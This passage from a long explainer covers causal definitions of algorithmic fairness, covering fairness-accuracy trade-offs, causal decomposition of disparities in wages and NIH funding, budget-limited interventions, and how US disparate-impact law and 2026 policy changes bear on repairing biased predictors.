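With selection on predictors, there was no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because this kind of selection leaves the relationship between people's traits and their outcomes unchanged, so knowing the group doesn't improve predictions. With selection on the outcome, the fair model lost 1.6 points on the biased data but gained about 1 point on the unbiased data, where it matched a model trained on unbiased data. With measurement error, the fair model gained 1.7 points on the unbiased data but was still almost 5 points below the model trained on that data, presumably because it had still learned from wrong labels.

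Anthis and Veitch also show how to check for counterfactual fairness without observing counterfactuals. They prove that, if effects do not happen to cancel, counterfactual fairness coincides with a group criterion that depends on the source of the bias: demographic parity for measurement error, equalized odds for selection on the outcome, and calibration for selection on predictors. Calibration here means that people who receive the same prediction have the same average outcome in each group. In their experiments, the fair model came within 0.4 points of meeting the matching criterion and missed the other two by 8 points or more. An auditor can calculate all three from data, but needs to know the source of the bias to choose the right one.

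### Losses that a causal graph can avoid

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as conflicting demands for stability. Fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, but a model can become more accurate on past records by using any helpful correlation, including those that depend on the attribute. They argue that a causal graph can soften the conflict by showing which correlations the model must drop and which it can keep.

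Binkyte and colleagues give the example of a simulated model that predicts whether a hospital will readmit a patient. Age group, the protected attribute, affects readmission directly, through laboratory results, and through insurance type. They accept only the path through laboratory results as fair. A method that penalized all dependence on age weakened both indirect paths and lost substantial accuracy. A method with access to the causal graph removed the variables on the unfair paths and kept the laboratory results. The simulation used a single causal model chosen to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a graph would preserve in practice.

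In the hiring model, too, removing only the unfair effect increases the error less than closing the whole gap. If only the direct effect is unfair, the trimmed predictor removes it and adds 0.25 to the error. The adjusted predictor closes the whole gap and adds 2.25, which is 2 more than necessary.

Binkyte and colleagues also propose judging models by their accuracy under interventions instead of on past data. This makes sense when a correlation is likely to stop holding, such as one produced by a particular hospital's equipment. It is less convincing when the intervention removes an effect that will still exist when the model is in use. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that some tensions can't be resolved, including disagreements about whether a real causal relationship is a fair basis for decisions.

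### From prediction errors to decisions

An employer cares about prediction errors mainly because they change whom it hires. Suppose that it hires the half of applicants with the highest predictions and that e is normally distributed. The table shows who is hired and how well they perform.

| Predictor | Share of hires from group 0 | Average performance of hires |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7% | 3.06 |
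| Refitted or trimmed | 16% | 3.01 |
| Adjusted | 50% | 2.30 |
| Constant, with a lottery | 50% | 1.50 |

Removing the direct effect more than doubles group 0's share of the jobs and lowers average performance by only 0.05. The applicants who gain or lose a job are close to the cutoff, so swapping them barely changes average performance. The refitted and trimmed predictors have different errors, but they rank applicants identically and lead to the same hires. Prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to how much a repair lowers the performance of the people hired.

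In the last two rows, the adjusted predictor and the lottery both hire equally from the two groups, but the lottery's hires perform 0.8 points worse on average. An employer who values performance would therefore prefer the adjusted predictor, no matter how much they also value diversity.

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that causal definitions of fairness usually lead to this second kind of loss. They consider decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting to a college and on how to rank applicants within each group, but who may disagree about how much to value diversity. The theorem covers three definitions: counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. For almost every possible population, if a policy satisfies one of these definitions, the college could adopt another that all these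 decision-makers would prefer.

The proof begins with policies that are not wasteful. If a college admits one applicant and rejects a better one from the same group, it could swap them, which would keep diversity the same and make everyone in the class happier. A policy that leaves no such swaps has to admit everyone above a single cutoff in each group and no one below it.

With two groups, the college has two cutoffs, but once it chooses one, the number of places determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who would not. The college can choose the one free cutoff to satisfy one of these conditions, but it will satisfy the other only by coincidence. Even then, moving a few applicants from one side of a cutoff to the other would break the equality. "Almost every" here means that exceptions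 are possible but as rare as a dart landing on the exact center of a board.

### An admissions example with 100,000 applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants competing for 50,000 college places. A third of the applicants belong to a racial group that has fewer educational opportunities on average. Opportunities affect academic preparation, and both affect test scores. Preparation also affects the chance of graduating. The college sees only an applicant's race and test score.

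"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" computes the best college admissions policy that satisfies each of five causal definitions of fairness. The college in its example values admitting a member of the disadvantaged group as much as an extra 25 percentage points in an applicant's chance of graduating. For every definition, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

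Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit every applicant with probability one half, and so did a path-specific version that prohibited only the influence of race through opportunities and test scores. This lottery would give the disadvantaged group about a third of the places. Admitting the half of each group most likely to graduate would keep the same racial mix and produce more graduates. The college could then increase diversity too by moving a few places to the disadvantaged group, and it would still have more graduates than under the lottery.

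The lottery follows from a short argument:

1. Take the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission and call that chance p.
2. Fairness requires p to equal the average chance these applicants would have had in the other group.
3. No one's chance exceeds p, so the average can equal p only if every score they might have had in the other group also brings a chance of p.
4. In this example they might have had any score, so everyone in the other group must have a chance of p.
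5. The same comparison in reverse gives everyone in the first group a chance of p as well.

If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, the fairness rule would allow it to use age. The college would then admit people by age and ignore their test scores, which few people would want.

### How far do these results reach?

Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that the forced lottery disappears if race changes everyone's score by the same amount, because the college can then set cutoffs for each race that differ by that amount. They consider such uniform effects unusual in practice. The hiring model does have a uniform effect, so its adjusted predictor can be counterfactually fair and still use the test.

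Even a very small departure from uniformity forces the employer back to a lottery. Suppose the scores applicants would get in the two groups have a correlation of 0.99. An applicant's actual score then almost determines the score they would get in the other group, but that score could in principle still take any value, so the argument applies and the employer has to ignore the test. Yet the adjusted predictor would be almost perfectly fair. For an applicant from group 0 who scored 1, its prediction would differ by only 0.01 from the average prediction that similar applicants would have received in group 1. In this case, the absurd result comes from demanding exact equality, and an employer that tolerated small differences could keep using the test.

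The lottery theorem also applies only when fairness must hold among people who share every trait the decision-maker observes. Some versions of path-specific fairness, including Nabi and Shpitser's, compare broader groups and so don't force a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues find that the resulting policies are still typically worse for everyone in the class.

Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding than the other definitions, and a policy can sometimes satisfy it without waste. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no policy can do so when the group the college wants to favor has a lower average graduation rate, which is common. Their proof assumes that chances of graduating follow a particular family of distributions within each group.

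The broader theorem has exceptions too. In the hiring model, neither the trimmed nor the adjusted predictor is wasteful, because each hires the best applicants within each group. The model has a single score and a uniform group effect, and real data are rarely so simple. But the theorem establishes only that a better policy exists, not how much better it is, and a college might consider a small loss acceptable.

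A more fundamental limit is that the theorem covers only decision-makers who judge a policy by the people it admits and who all rank applicants within a group in the same order. This excludes someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect an applicant's chances, even when this produces more graduates and more diversity. It also excludes someone who would prefer an applicant from a poor school to a slightly stronger one from a good school within the same racial group. These people could reasonably favor the policy that counts as worse for everyone under the theorem.

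Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences and counting diversity among the things a college values, instead of imposing fairness as a separate constraint. The college would still need causal reasoning to estimate how admission changes each applicant's chance of graduating. It would also have to decide openly how many graduates it would give up for a more diverse class.

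## Changing the conditions instead of the model

The repairs described so far change how people are scored or selected, but not the schooling, housing or treatment that made the groups different. A college that weighs the number of graduates against diversity likewise takes its applicants' preparation as given. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) argues that constraining predictions is often "too little, too late", because people in disadvantaged groups have already lost opportunities by the time anyone collects the training data.

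Suppose a training scheme in the hiring model raises the skill that the test measures by 1 point for everyone in group 0. This halves the effect of group membership on the score, and the gap in job performance falls from 3 to 2. The full predictor, X + W, still has an error of 1, because the scheme changes people's skills but not how much those skills contribute to performance. The table adds the scheme to the earlier comparison, in which the employer hires the half of applicants with the highest predictions.

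| Predictor | Training scheme | Share of hires from group 0 | Average performance of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 7% | 3.06 |
| Trimmed | No | 16% | 3.01 |
| Full | Yes | 16% | 3.17 |
| Trimmed | Yes | 31% | 3.09 |

Repairing the model and training the applicants each raise group 0's share of the jobs to 16%, but the repair slightly lowers the performance of the people hired, while the training raises it. The table does not include the cost of the training. Training also takes time, so it does not help people who are applying now.

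The scheme has to improve the skill, not just the score. Coaching that raised group 0's scores by a point without making anyone better at the job would leave the performance gap at 3 and increase the full predictor's error to 1.5. In the twin model, where W is a supervisor's later rating, raising W would not improve performance.

An employer that has repaired its model also needs to update the repair when conditions change. The adjusted predictor subtracts 2 points from group 1's scores, but after the training, group 1 scores only 1 point higher on average than group 0. Without an update, the predictor would rate group 1 a point lower on average than group 0, although group 1 still performs 2 points better.

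### Choosing which mediator to change

To turn a causal diagnosis into a target, researchers who study health disparities ask how much of a disparity would remain if a changeable mediator had the same distribution in both groups. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, explain that this analysis has a causal interpretation that doesn't require imagining an intervention on race itself. This avoids much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the imagined change is to schooling or income.

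For example, *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) considers reducing Black women's exposure to childhood abuse to white men's level. The calculation assigns each Black woman a level of abuse drawn at random from white men's distribution, so it doesn't require estimating how much abuse a particular woman would have suffered as a white man.

Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, applied this approach to the wages of 1,154 American men. An earlier analysis had found that most of the gap between Black and white men's wages disappeared among men with the same score on a test taken in youth. But that analysis ignored childhood poverty, which can lower both test scores and wages. Jackson and VanderWeele wanted to know what would happen if the test scores became equal while the difference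 in childhood circumstances remained. They fitted three regressions of the logarithm of wages:

1. On race. The coefficient φ₁ is the whole gap.
2. On race and childhood circumstances. The coefficient γ₁ is the gap among men from similar homes, and γ₂ is the effect of childhood circumstances on wages.
3. On race, childhood circumstances and test scores. The coefficient θ₁ is the gap among men who are also alike in their scores, and θ₂ is the part of the effect of childhood circumstances that bypasses the scores.

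All three also adjust for background traits such as age. The gap that would remain after equalizing test scores is

θ₁ + (θ₂/γ₂)(φ₁ − γ₁)

The first term is the gap that neither scores nor childhood circumstances explain. In the second term, φ₁ − γ₁ is the part of the gap due to childhood circumstances, and θ₂/γ₂ is the fraction of that part that would remain if scores were equalized. The hiring model has no confounder, so the second term is zero and equalizing scores would leave a gap of 1.

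The table shows the results of several hypothetical interventions. A gap of −0.41 in log wages means that Black men typically earned about 34% less than white men.

| What becomes equal | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men from similar homes | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Test scores and childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
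| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |
| Years of schooling alone | −0.41 | −0.30 | 27% |

The second row resembles an ordinary mediation analysis. It matches poor Black children only with poor white children, whose scores are also low, so much of the overall gap would remain. The fourth row matches Black men's scores to those of white men as a whole.

Equalizing scores would narrow the wage gap much more than equalizing years spent in school, so a government that only kept Black students in school longer might narrow it less than it hoped. The estimates for incarceration show the same contrast, with a reduction of 65% for scores and 13% for years of schooling. But the remaining wage gap of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the true figure could be close to zero or most of the original gap. The calculation also assumes that the analysts measured everything that influences both scores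 and wages, but Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that they had no data on parents' occupations, for example.

A government also cannot change test scores directly. Jackson and VanderWeele suggest separating school funding from local property taxes, or giving more federal money to schools with many low-income students, but they do not estimate how much either policy would raise scores. One way to avoid this problem is to study participation in a real program. *Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women’s diets?* uses trial data from Odisha, India, to examine how inequalities in diet would change if all groups took part equally. It separates differences in participation from differences in how much participants benefit. If one group benefits less, recruiting more of its members may not close the gap.

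### A target that is not yet a policy

*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, October 2026) applied the same method to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Reviewers give each grant proposal a preliminary score, and a panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half. In data from 2014 to 2016, panels discussed 56.4% of proposals from white researchers and 43.9% of those from Black researchers. Prakash and colleagues put the gap at 12.3 percentage points.

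They estimate that equalizing the preliminary overall scores would reduce this gap to 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalizing career stage, type of degree and the institution's prestige together would barely reduce it, and the same is true of equalizing the scientific area, or the shares of renewed and resubmitted proposals.

The result is less informative than it looks, because the preliminary scores largely determine which proposals a panel discusses. It traces the problem to an earlier step but doesn't explain why the scores differ. Two experiments that Prakash and colleagues describe had different results. When researchers removed applicants' names, the racial difference in average scores halved. When others swapped the names on 48 otherwise identical applications, they found little or no difference. The NIH would choose a different remedy if reviewers were reacting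 to names than if Black researchers had less access to mentors and collaborators.

The analysis is more useful for judging a reform the NIH has already made. Since January 2025, reviewers no longer give the investigators and their institution separate scores from 1 to 9. They record only whether the expertise and resources are appropriate or have gaps, a change meant to reduce the influence of reputation. Prakash and colleagues converted the old ratings into two categories and recalculated which proposals panels would have discussed. The racial gap hardly changed when they used cutoffs that fit past decisions. They had no data from the new system, so their assumptions about how reviewers behave may be wrong.

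### Spending a limited budget

Because NIH panels discuss only about half of the proposals, a better score for one applicant can push another's proposal out of the discussion. Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one person depends on what others receive. In *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (2019), Kusner, Russell and colleagues allow for interference when deciding who should receive a limited number of grants, subsidies or other interventions. They distinguish a prediction, which the decision-maker controls completely, from an impact such as a graduate's later salary, which also depends on the rest of society.

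In the notation used here, d is the full list of who receives an intervention, b is the number the budget allows, and Yᵢ(x, d) is the outcome for person i in group x. The decision-maker looks for the list that will

maximize the sum of E[Yᵢ(xᵢ, d)] over everyone

subject to two conditions: d contains at most b interventions, and

E[Yᵢ(xᵢ, d)] − E[Yᵢ(x′, d)] ≤ τ for every person i and every other group x′

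The difference in the second condition is what a person gains from belonging to their own group, given who receives the interventions. Kusner and colleagues call it counterfactual privilege, and the user chooses its limit, τ. They limit only gains. Limiting losses too could rule out a plan just because a disadvantaged person would have done better still in another group. They calculate the privilege from traits that the protected attribute does not influence. The analyst then needs an equation for the outcome but not for every mediator, and could in principle estimate that equation by experiment.

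Kusner and colleagues' housing example shows why total benefit is not enough to choose between plans. Two neighbors have the same qualifications but different races, and the government can pay for only one of them to move somewhere with better transport. If the neighbor from the majority group moves, that neighbor will earn $100,000 a year and the other $10,000. If the other neighbor moves, the majority neighbor will earn $60,000 and the other $50,000. Both plans produce $110,000 in total, but the first leaves a difference of $90,000. Kusner and colleagues say the second plan meets a limit of zero, but they check only the person who receives the subsidy. The majority neighbor still earns $10,000 more, so by the same comparison the limit would have to be at least $10,000.

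They then applied the method to 345 New York City high schools, imagining that the US Department of Education would pay for 25 of them to hire a calculus teacher. The aim was to increase the share of students taking college entrance exams. A new teacher could also help students from neighboring schools, who can sometimes take classes there. The effect of calculus classes could vary with a school's racial composition. To measure privilege, the researchers compared each school with imagined versions whose students were all Black, all Hispanic or all white.

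Without a limit on privilege, 23 of the 25 grants went to majority-white schools, where the model predicted the largest gains. With a strict limit, the grants went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools, and majority-white schools received grants again when the limit was loosened. Changing real conditions can therefore widen a gap if the people who are already ahead gain the most from each dollar.

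The gains in this exercise were predicted from existing differences between schools, and no school actually received a teacher. Schools that offer calculus may differ from the rest in ways the model omits. The choice of schools also depends on the goal. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) revisited the problem with data on 490 New York schools and found that a different model and objective could select a completely different set of schools.

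Some interventions cannot reduce counterfactual privilege, no matter who receives them. Kusner and colleagues (2018) show that this happens when an intervention would help members of every group equally, and say the answer then is "real-world design" instead of a better algorithm. But such an intervention can still narrow the average gap between groups. If training adds a point for anyone who attends and only group 0 attends, the gap in the hiring model falls from 3 to 2. Their measure stays the same because it compares each person with a version of themselves in another group who receives the same training.

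### Treating people according to how much they benefit

Doctors with too few operating rooms or ventilators face a similar choice. In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) define a patient's benefit as how much treatment raises the chance of a good outcome for people with the same recorded traits. Their minimum requirement, benefit fairness, is that men and women with the same benefit have the same chance of treatment. A hospital can meet it by treating the patients with the highest benefit until it runs out of places. If patients tie for the last places, it treats the same proportion of tied men and tied women. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that no other policy within the budget has a better expected outcome, so requiring benefit fairness at this stage does not worsen the expected outcome.

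Benefit fairness can still produce very unequal treatment. In one example, surgery raises a cancer patient's chance of surviving two years by a third of the severity of the illness, which runs from 0 to 1. Women have regular screening, so doctors catch their cancers earlier and the women's illness is less severe on average. If the hospital can operate on half of its patients, it chooses those with a severity above 0.5, which is 75% of the men and 25% of the women.

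If the clinicians consider this difference unfair, they can estimate how ill each woman would have been without the earlier diagnosis, assuming that women would keep their rank, and choose patients by the benefit of surgery adjusted to that estimate. Half of each sex then has surgery. By the example's equations, a man now needs a severity of about 0.71 to qualify and a woman 0.29, and surgery saves 11.6 people per 100 patients instead of 12.5. The adjustment moves operations from sicker men to healthier women because of a difference in screening, but it doesn't change the screening. Screening men as regularly as women would remove the difference.

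Plečko and Bareinboim also analyzed the records of 50,827 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Of these patients, 10.6% went on a ventilator within two days. The table breaks down the difference between men's and women's ventilation rates, in percentage points.

| Policy | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Highest estimated benefit | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
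| Highest benefit, without the direct effect of sex | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Most of the reduction came from choosing patients by their estimated benefit, before the researchers removed any causal path. The indirect part grew because men were more severely ill, which is a medical reason to ventilate them. But the researchers estimated benefit from past changes in patients' blood oxygen, and no hospital has tested either policy. If men gain more from ventilation than equally ill women do, the last step gives up some of that gain.

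### Who should act?

Even a reliable estimate of what would close a gap does not determine who should close it. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) trace this problem to how researchers define fairness. Most start by imagining a just world, measure how far a decision system departs from it, and modify the system to reduce the difference. Political philosophers call this approach ideal theory, and Fazelpour and Lipton argue that two of its known weaknesses also affect work on algorithmic fairness.

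Moving closer to the ideal in some respect may not be an improvement. A just society might ignore race, but ignoring race now would not necessarily undo the effects of past discrimination. Fazelpour and Lipton give an example from admissions to a graduate program in computer science, where an algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their sex. It did so by favoring subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction. This put women applying in machine learning, where they were scarcer, at a disadvantage. The measured disparity disappeared, but the algorithm gave women a reason to avoid the subfields where they were most underrepresented.

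The other weakness is that measuring the distance from an ideal does not show who is responsible for the gap. If sex affects education and education affects hiring, a causal analysis can measure the effect along that path, but it cannot determine how much of that effect the employer is responsible for. Fazelpour and Lipton therefore extend their criticism to causal definitions of fairness. They also point out that decision-makers should not expect to end every disparity by themselves, because they control only their own predictions, while the data reflect the choices of many others.

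This is a good argument against treating a fairness score as proof of fairness, but a weaker one against studying causal paths. Fazelpour and Lipton call many fairness measures useful diagnostics. Their recommended alternative starts from actual complaints and requires understanding what causes an injustice and what a proposed remedy would do. A path analysis partly explains the cause. It can also rule out remedies. In the hiring model, for example, even training that made the groups' scores equal would leave a performance gap of 1.

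That remaining point may be what the employer is best placed to change. The direct arrow runs from group membership to job performance, so it could represent managers who give group 1 better equipment or more help. If the employer gave everyone the same support, the gap would fall from 3 to 2 without any change to the schools. The employer can also pay for training, recruit from different places, or replace a test that measures something the job does not need. It cannot change applicants' childhoods, and it may have little influence over local housing or school budgets, which are matters for governments. Meanwhile, it still has to choose among today's applicants using a scoring rule that the law permits.

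## Which paths the law condemns and which repairs it allows

Two doctrines of US discrimination law govern an employer's scoring rule. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, either deliberately or by using the attribute openly, as when an employer prefers men. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a disadvantage without good enough reason. An employer who sets a strength test that few women pass may be liable for disparate impact, even if it never thought about sex.

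*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the three steps of a disparate impact case. The plaintiff shows that a practice selects one group at a lower rate. The defendant can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business goal, a defense called business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would serve the goal equally well with a smaller disparity.

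### How the doctrines map onto causal paths

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* links disparate treatment to direct effects, disparate impact to indirect effects, and business necessity to the choice of allowed paths. In the hiring model, the direct effect of 1 would then be disparate treatment, and the indirect effect of 2 would be disparate impact unless the employer could show that the job requires what the test measures.

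This mapping works less well for COMPAS. The same analysis found a direct effect of race on the program's predictions and concluded that the predictions violate the disparate treatment doctrine. But COMPAS does not take race as an input, so the effect must run through inputs that the graph omits. A lawyer would normally call that disparate impact, unless the developer had picked those inputs to disadvantage non-white defendants.

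An indirect path can also count as disparate treatment when the decision-maker intends to discriminate. A lender who rejects applicants from a postcode because of the race of the people who live there discriminates deliberately, even though on a causal graph race affects the decision through a mediator, the postcode.

A causal analysis traces how race influences a decision, while a plaintiff in a disparate impact case has to show that a particular practice produced the difference in selection rates, whether or not race caused the trait that the practice rewards. A rule that favors older applicants can have a disparate impact on a racial group that happens to be younger, so the doctrine covers spurious effects as well as indirect ones.

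### Business necessity as an input

The procedure in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* starts from a list of the effects that business necessity permits. It then checks that each permitted effect is the same in the predictor as in the recorded outcome, and that every other effect in the predictor is zero. A predictor that fails any check fails the test. The procedure does not repair predictors, so Plečko and Bareinboim used fairadapt to build one that would pass.

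In the COMPAS example, the court permits only the spurious effect. The table shows how much each effect adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| COMPAS predictions | 6.0 ± 3.0 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |
| Repaired predictions | −0.7 ± 1.1 | 0.3 ± 2.0 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

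COMPAS fails on both forbidden effects, while the repaired predictor passes. But if the court had permitted the indirect effect, which runs through criminal records, the repaired predictor would have failed for removing it.

The two researchers call their choice of permitted effects "arbitrary", and they built predictors for four different choices. Permitting nothing gave the smallest racial gap. Permitting both the indirect and spurious effects gave the largest gap, but its predictions were the most accurate and differed least in meaning between the groups. All four predictors came from the same data and graph, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one, so a judge or legislator has to decide.

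This procedure also treats all the mediators as one path, but a court could accept adult convictions as a basis for prediction and reject juvenile ones. A more detailed graph can separate the two, though the number of paths to check may then grow very quickly.

It also matters who has to prove necessity, because the side with the burden of proof loses when the data cannot settle how large an effect is. Plečko and Bareinboim write in their work on accuracy that the plaintiff has this burden, whereas in the three steps above the defendant does. They also cite European Court of Justice rulings in which a large enough loss of accuracy helped to justify a practice.

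### Correcting scores by group

Even when an employer knows which path is unfair, the law may forbid the most direct repair. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, to stop employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The adjusted predictor subtracts 2 points from the score of everyone in group 1, so an employer could not lawfully use it if the groups were races or sexes. Reject-option classification breaks the rule on cutoffs, and fairadapt would probably break the rule on scores because it rewrites each new applicant's record. The law makes no exception for scores lowered by unequal schooling, even if an analyst can estimate the difference accurately.

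The ban covers tests, but the general rule against disparate treatment causes a similar problem elsewhere. For example, to subtract the interviewer's extra point for group 1, an employer has to use group membership in each decision, and would therefore be treating people differently by group.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that New Haven, Connecticut, had committed disparate treatment by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam instead of adjusting them. White candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic candidates, and the city feared a disparate impact suit. It was sued instead by firefighters who had done well. The Court held that an employer who takes such a step because of race needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It left employers free to consider race beforehand,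 when designing a test that gives every group a fair chance.

Scholars disagree about whether *Ricci* limits changes to a model already in use. Joshua Kroll and colleagues warned in 2017 that it might prevent an organization from correcting an algorithm after seeing the racial pattern in its results. The law professor Pauline Kim replied that the New Haven firefighters had a claim to their exam results because they had studied for the exam and passed it. Future applicants have no comparable claim to being scored by the old model, so on Kim's reading an employer can replace it.

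The trimmed predictor uses group membership only in training, and two applicants with the same score always get the same prediction, which seems easy to defend. A model trained to select equal shares of each group is harder to defend, because it can reach the target by favoring traits that stand in for membership, as the graduate program did when it favored the subfields women choose. Everyone faces the same formula, but its designers picked it for its effect on the groups. The graduate program may have committed disparate treatment if the term means acting for a racial or sexual purpose, but not if it means classifying people when deciding about them.

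Lenders may also have no record of applicants' race to train a model on, because Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, limits the collection of data on protected attributes.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued New Jersey over this conflict in September, Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the state's rule lets a plaintiff rely on census figures instead of a lender's own applicants, and that the gap need not be large or statistically meaningful. It argues that the surest way for a lender to avoid liability is to take race into account, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the article appeared. Based on the hiring model, the complaint seems to have some force for a lender who must close a gap completely, since an employer who sees only the score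 and prefers higher scores cannot hire equally from both groups. But disparate impact law does not usually require a zero gap, and a lender can also defend a criterion as necessary or look for a better one.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a disparate impact case links a finding to a remedy, because the alternative that proves the plaintiff's case is also one the defendant could adopt. But this step compares selection rates and business results without considering the causal paths behind them, so a model that narrowed the gap by offsetting one unfair effect with another would qualify.

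It also requires that the business lose nothing. In the hiring model, replacing the full predictor with the trimmed one more than doubles group 0's share of the jobs but slightly lowers the average performance of those hired. On a strict reading, that small loss disqualifies the trimmed predictor as an alternative. If the groups were races, the employer would have to give up the full predictor anyway, but only because that predictor openly uses group membership.

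Laufer and colleagues show that a court cannot judge an alternative by its measured performance alone. Suppose a plaintiff has the lender's old loan records and a list of its later applicants. The plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly the past borrowers who repaid, plus every later applicant. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity on the new ones, but it is useless. More realistic models can also produce misleadingly good results by memorizing data. The researchers therefore define an alternative by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on new people. A court has to judge that partly from how complicated the model is.

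They also distinguish blame from repair. They would use only the data a lender had before deploying the model to decide whether it did something wrong. Otherwise, a plaintiff could search through models that had looked equally good at the time and pick the one that turned out best. All the data are useful for deciding what the lender should do next. A court that wants a single definition for both purposes will have to compromise.

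A defendant may argue that some disparity is unavoidable if a model is to be accurate. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 would repay in the first group and 40 in the second. Score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad ones. A perfect model scores 1 and approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The best model with equal approval rates has to turn away 20 good borrowers from the first group or approve 20 bad ones from the second, so it scores 0.8. A lender whose model approves 80% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones scores only 0.5, so equal approval rates are possible without a lower score. But this shows only that some list of approvals would do better. The lender may not have the information to draw up that list in advance.

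Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently come as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. They also prove that finding out whether any alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The difficulty of the search is therefore a valid objection only if the law counts very small improvements.

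Their experiments used a simple search that retrained a model up to 100 times, on random samples of the training data or with different random seeds, and kept the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on separate data. The table shows how that version differs from the average of the 100 versions on a third set of data. The models predict income in the Adult records, and utility is the score from the loan example.

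| Model and search | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 | +0.012 |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. The random forest improved on both measures, while logistic regression lost utility. On the much smaller German Credit data, where the gap was already tiny, no search reduced it significantly. Searching this way also avoids most of the legal objections to the means of repair, because the firm uses group membership only to choose between finished models. But it can find only the models that random variation happens to produce, and most of the reductions were small.

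The search often did not choose the version with the smallest gap on the final data. For the random forest, it chose the best of the 100 versions only 30% to 37% of the time. A firm that searches honestly will therefore reject some models that later prove less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing it for that.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether an alternative exists. It counts only models that are at least as accurate for each group, which prevents a firm from narrowing the gap by making worse predictions for one group. The test assumes that no alternative exists unless the data provide enough evidence against that assumption, so a regulator with little data will often fail to detect an alternative even when one exists.

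### US policy in December 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, followed with a rule in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which applies to neutral practices. It also banned one group-conscious remedy by stopping lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who can join special purpose credit programs, which serve groups with particular needs. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

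Other agencies made similar changes. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The health department also dropped the standard, in a rule that KFF analyzes in *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

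For employers, the most important document may be a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office considers the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and a practice would need only to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. This standard would allow almost every indirect causal path.

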